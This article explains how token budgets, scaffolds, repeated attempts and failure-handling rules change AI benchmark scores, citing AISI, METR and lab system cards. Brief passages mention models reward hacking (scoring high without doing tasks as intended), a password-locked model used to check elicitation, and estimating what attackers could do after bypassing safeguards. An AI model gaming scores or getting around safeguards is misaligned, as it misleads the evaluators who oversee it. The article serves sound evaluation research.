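Here $y$ is the score at a given number of tokens, and $g_{\text{cap}}$ is in points per tenfold increase in budget. If a score rises from 70.0% at 5 million tokens to 70.6% at 10 million, $g_{\text{cap}}$ is about 2. The team treated values below 1 as a plateau. By that rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on a set of 71 short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

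AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model answering a medical question has no such check. But the weak result on HealthBench may also come from the scaffold or from the language model that graded the answers.

### Several answers or several runs

The scores above credit a model if any answer in a trajectory is correct, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. This makes them similar to pass@k. When the team counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse.

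The first two columns below show how much scores rose after the first submission. The last two compare one long run with ten runs that split the same total budget and count as a success if any one of them succeeds.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | 41.7% | 60.6% |
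| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (Hard) | 12.7 points | 15.7 points | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On the exam, it let a model rule out candidate answers one by one, and the model typically needed 12 or 13 submissions to get most of the benefit. The team had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by trying every option. Even so, as with pass@k, the 25-point gain depends on someone being able to check the answers, so it is weak evidence of how well a model would answer such questions for most people.

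Splitting the token budget among ten runs helps only when each run gets enough tokens to make progress. Ten runs began to outperform one at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run, so an evaluator who gave them many short attempts would have underestimated them.

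### How a fixed cap changes a comparison

Long tasks use more tokens, so a fixed token cap cuts them off first. AISI found that the compute an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need for the task. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

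This affects comparisons because newer models tend to gain more from a large budget. AISI measured the 80% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with 80% probability, on its short hacking tasks:

| Budget per task | One recent model | Current frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | about 40 minutes | about 2 hours |
| 50 million tokens | about 4 hours | about 14 hours |

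When the budget rises from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the frontier model's lead in time horizon grows from a little over an hour to about ten hours, although the ratio between the two models' horizons rises only from 3 to 3.5. Giving only the weaker model the larger budget could reverse their order, because its horizon with 50 million tokens is twice as long as the frontier model's with 2.5 million.

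The cap also changes how fast models appear to improve. For models from the past year, AISI's estimated trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. With that difference, a horizon that seems to double every eight months under the lower cap would double every five months under the higher one. AISI's estimates come from a small number of models and one kind of task.

McFadyen and colleagues found that, on all six benchmarks they could analyse by task, newer models solved more tasks at least twice in repeated runs. The newer models were also more reliable on those tasks in five of the six benchmarks, but used significantly fewer tokens in only four. Progress therefore came more from solving harder tasks than from using fewer tokens on the same ones, and a low token cap can hide gains on harder tasks.

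### The software around the model

A change of scaffold can matter more than a change in reasoning effort. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games in which an agent has to work out the rules and goals by exploring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of the same model with two scaffolds. The standard one carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other, from OpenAI, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives these results:

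| Scaffold | Reasoning effort | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| OpenAI's | High | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| OpenAI's | None | 96.7% | not given |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of retained reasoning and compaction. The standard scaffold discarded reasoning that later moves could have used, which probably made the model repeat work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown the same weakness. On games that both set-ups solved, OpenAI's scaffold used 49% fewer tokens than the standard one.

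Any developer can use these features, so OpenAI's scaffold seems a reasonable configuration in Greenblatt's sense, and Astra's 62.7% on the standard scaffold understates what it can do. But the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% was unfair, because only Astra's score came from OpenAI's scaffold. On the standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

More elaborate software does not always help. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compared METR's own general-purpose scaffolds with two commercial coding products that their makers had optimised for their own models. When METR resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples for Opus 4.5, which is no clear advantage, and Codex did so in 14.5% for GPT-5. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32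 million tokens barely changed its result.

Part of the explanation may be that people usually supervise these products while they work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a test by offering further help to a user who did not exist. METR also describes its adaptation of the two products as "rough around the edges", so better integration might have raised their scores somewhat.

### Metrics that account for spending

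If a score keeps rising with the budget, a single number leaves out much of the result. In a July 2026 note, METR sets out metrics based on two curves, $s_A(x)$ for an agent's score after spending $x$ and $s_H(x)$ for a human's. The spending can be in money, time or tokens. An invented example shows how the metrics can disagree:

| Spending | Agent A | Agent B | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50 | 30 | 5 |
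| $100 | 60 | 55 | 20 |
| $1,000 | 65 | 75 | 65 |
| $10,000 | 66 | 85 | 90 |

- Score at fixed spending is the usual way to report a result. Agent A wins at $10 and $100, and agent B wins at the two higher amounts.
- Score at the plateau is about 66 for A. B has no plateau in this range, so its highest score may still be too low.
- Spending at a fixed score measures efficiency. A reaches 60 points for $100, while B needs more. Only B reaches 75.
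- The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent still matches or beats the human, or $\sup\{x\ge 0 : s_A(x)\ge s_H(x)\}$. It is $1,000 for A and somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000 for B.

METR generally does not recommend one metric over another. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the high end of the curve matters most if the concern is a well-funded attacker, and the low end matters more if the concern is an attack that many people could afford.

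Evaluators can draw these curves by running the agent separately at each budget, or by doing one long run and recording the score along the way. The note also warns that the two methods give the same curve only if the agent does not plan around its budget. An agent that expects to have ten million tokens may explore for the first million, when it would have submitted an answer sooner under a tighter limit. McFadyen's curves come from long runs, so they may understate what a model could do with a small budget if it knew the limit.

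AISI and the security company Irregular measure cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $2 each and one succeeds, the cost per success is $20. If a larger budget raises the cost to $10 per attempt and six succeed, the figure falls to about $17. At $30 per attempt and seven successes, it rises to about $43. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found the same pattern, with cost per success falling and then rising as the budget grew. But the budget with the lowest cost per success is not always large enough to show a model's full capability. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average.

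### METR's procedure for handling failures

Evaluators also need a rule for failures that look easy to fix. METR's guidelines for capability elicitation, from 2024, aim to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further improvement, without requiring the evaluator to make every improvement first. They work as follows:

1. Give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, and provide a good scaffold. At a minimum, the model needs room for a chain of thought, a command line and a way to manage long tasks.
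2. Run it on a development set. Find the most important causes of failure, fix them and repeat. Stop when all the spurious failures are fixed and no major type remains. It is also enough to deal with the five most important types, if new ones keep appearing.
3. Run it on a separate test set and sort the remaining failures into three kinds, each with its own rule.
4. Look for signs of trouble, such as a development score far above the test score, and write a report that explains every imperfect run.

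A spurious failure does not reflect the model's ability and has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. In METR's comparison of scaffolds, for example, the scoring code rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. The evaluator corrects such failures even on the test set, by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, patching the run, or counting the run as a success.

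A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, an agent might misunderstand how an encryption scheme works and attack the wrong part of it. The evaluator should try to prevent such errors during development, for instance with better tools or training, but should count any that occur on the test set as failures.

A failure is a trade-off if it has an easy fix that could hurt performance on other tasks. Suppose an agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to work faster would fix this failure but might cause careless mistakes on other tasks. The evaluator can correct such failures on the test set, as if they were spurious, or look for a general fix on the development set and accept the failures that remain.

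These choices can change the score considerably. If 60 of 100 test runs succeed, the raw score is 60%. If 10 of the 40 failures are spurious, 20 are real and 10 are trade-offs, counting the spurious failures as successes raises the score to 70%, and also counting the trade-offs raises it to 80%. METR acknowledges in its evaluation guide that the procedure overestimates a model's capability if evaluators wrongly classify failures as spurious.

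Some failures are hard to classify. In one of METR's runs, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. This failure looks spurious if a reminder to use the remaining budget would fix it on every task, but it looks like a trade-off if the reminder would make the model abandon good plans too easily.

The guidelines' test is whether an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct the mistake. But METR had not confirmed by experiment that the three kinds are distinct or behave as it expected, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It suggested checking the whole procedure on a password-locked model. METR's list of updates up to November 2026 includes no revised guidelines.

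According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff currently choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run each test task six times. Afterwards, they check whether the model had enough tokens and look for reward hacks, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Checking for reward hacks matters more as elicitation improves, because a capable agent with a large token budget has more opportunities to find a flaw in the scoring.

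The AI Security Institute's 2025 protocol is for testing whether an elicitation technique works. Under its checklist, researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study, keep test data out of development and report techniques that failed so that colleagues do not repeat the work. For the elicitation itself, they fix glaring failures, use tools properly and try every prompting technique that might help, including chain of thought. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of this advice as norms that will change with experience.

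### What laboratories disclose

Published scores often come without the budget the model was given. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for the benchmarks in their study, including research papers, leaderboards and laboratories' system cards (the safety and performance reports released with new models). Of these, 42 gave no token limit, 47 gave no time limit, and 34 gave no number of attempts per task. Some of the tests may have had no token or time limit, but readers cannot tell. The audit did not cover prompts, exemplars or sampling settings.

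Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 discloses more than most. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic ran its coding tests with maximum reasoning effort and default sampling unless it stated otherwise, and averaged five trials. It took competitors' scores from their own reports instead of rerunning the tests, so the settings may differ between models. A correction to the card states that Fable 5 did best on the Vending-Bench benchmark at high rather than maximum effort.

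Safeguards make these scores harder to interpret. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on TerminalBench, a safety refusal switched the task to the older Opus 4.8 partway through, so the result measures a product that combines two models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* argues that testing without the safeguards would not solve this problem, because the public cannot use that version. Such a test would still help estimate what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards.

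OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts refusals as successes in its biology tests. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, or 90.0% with this adjustment, which moves it above OpenAI's warning threshold of 80%. The figures correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or partial answers. If Astra could answer those 16 as accurately as the other 44, it would score about 86%, still above the threshold.

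The card states that OpenAI tried various prompts and scaffolds where relevant, and it calls the results a lower bound on what the model might do. It describes the questions, scoring and experts' results for the virology and laboratory-protocol tests. It omits the prompts, exemplars and sampling settings for those tests, so another evaluator could not repeat the elicitation from the description.

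Developers can also change a setting without running new tests. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI generally treats the ordinary model's safety results as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more parallel computation, though it tested Pro separately in some cases. AISI's results suggest that separate testing matters most for capability tests on which extra attempts help.

Disclosing the basic settings takes little space. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), from the independent evaluator Vals AI, lists a temperature of 1, a limit of 128,000 output tokens and maximum effort.

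### One prompt or a thousand agents

Evaluators can put very different amounts of effort into eliciting capability from the same model. Suppose a laboratory prompts a model once on each of 1,000 unsolved mathematics problems, and the model solves 90.

The laboratory then has 1,000 agents, all running the same model, work together for several days on one of the remaining problems, and they solve it.

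A single prompt limits human effort but not necessarily computation, since a reasoning model can work on one prompt for a long time. Even so, the 910 failures in the first test are weak evidence of what the model cannot do, because it had only one attempt at each problem.

The second result is strong evidence of what the whole system can do, but it does not show what one agent could do alone or how much people contributed. If the laboratory's staff suggested a promising method at the start, the agents had less of the problem left to solve. Running the same agents again without the suggestion would help show how much it mattered.
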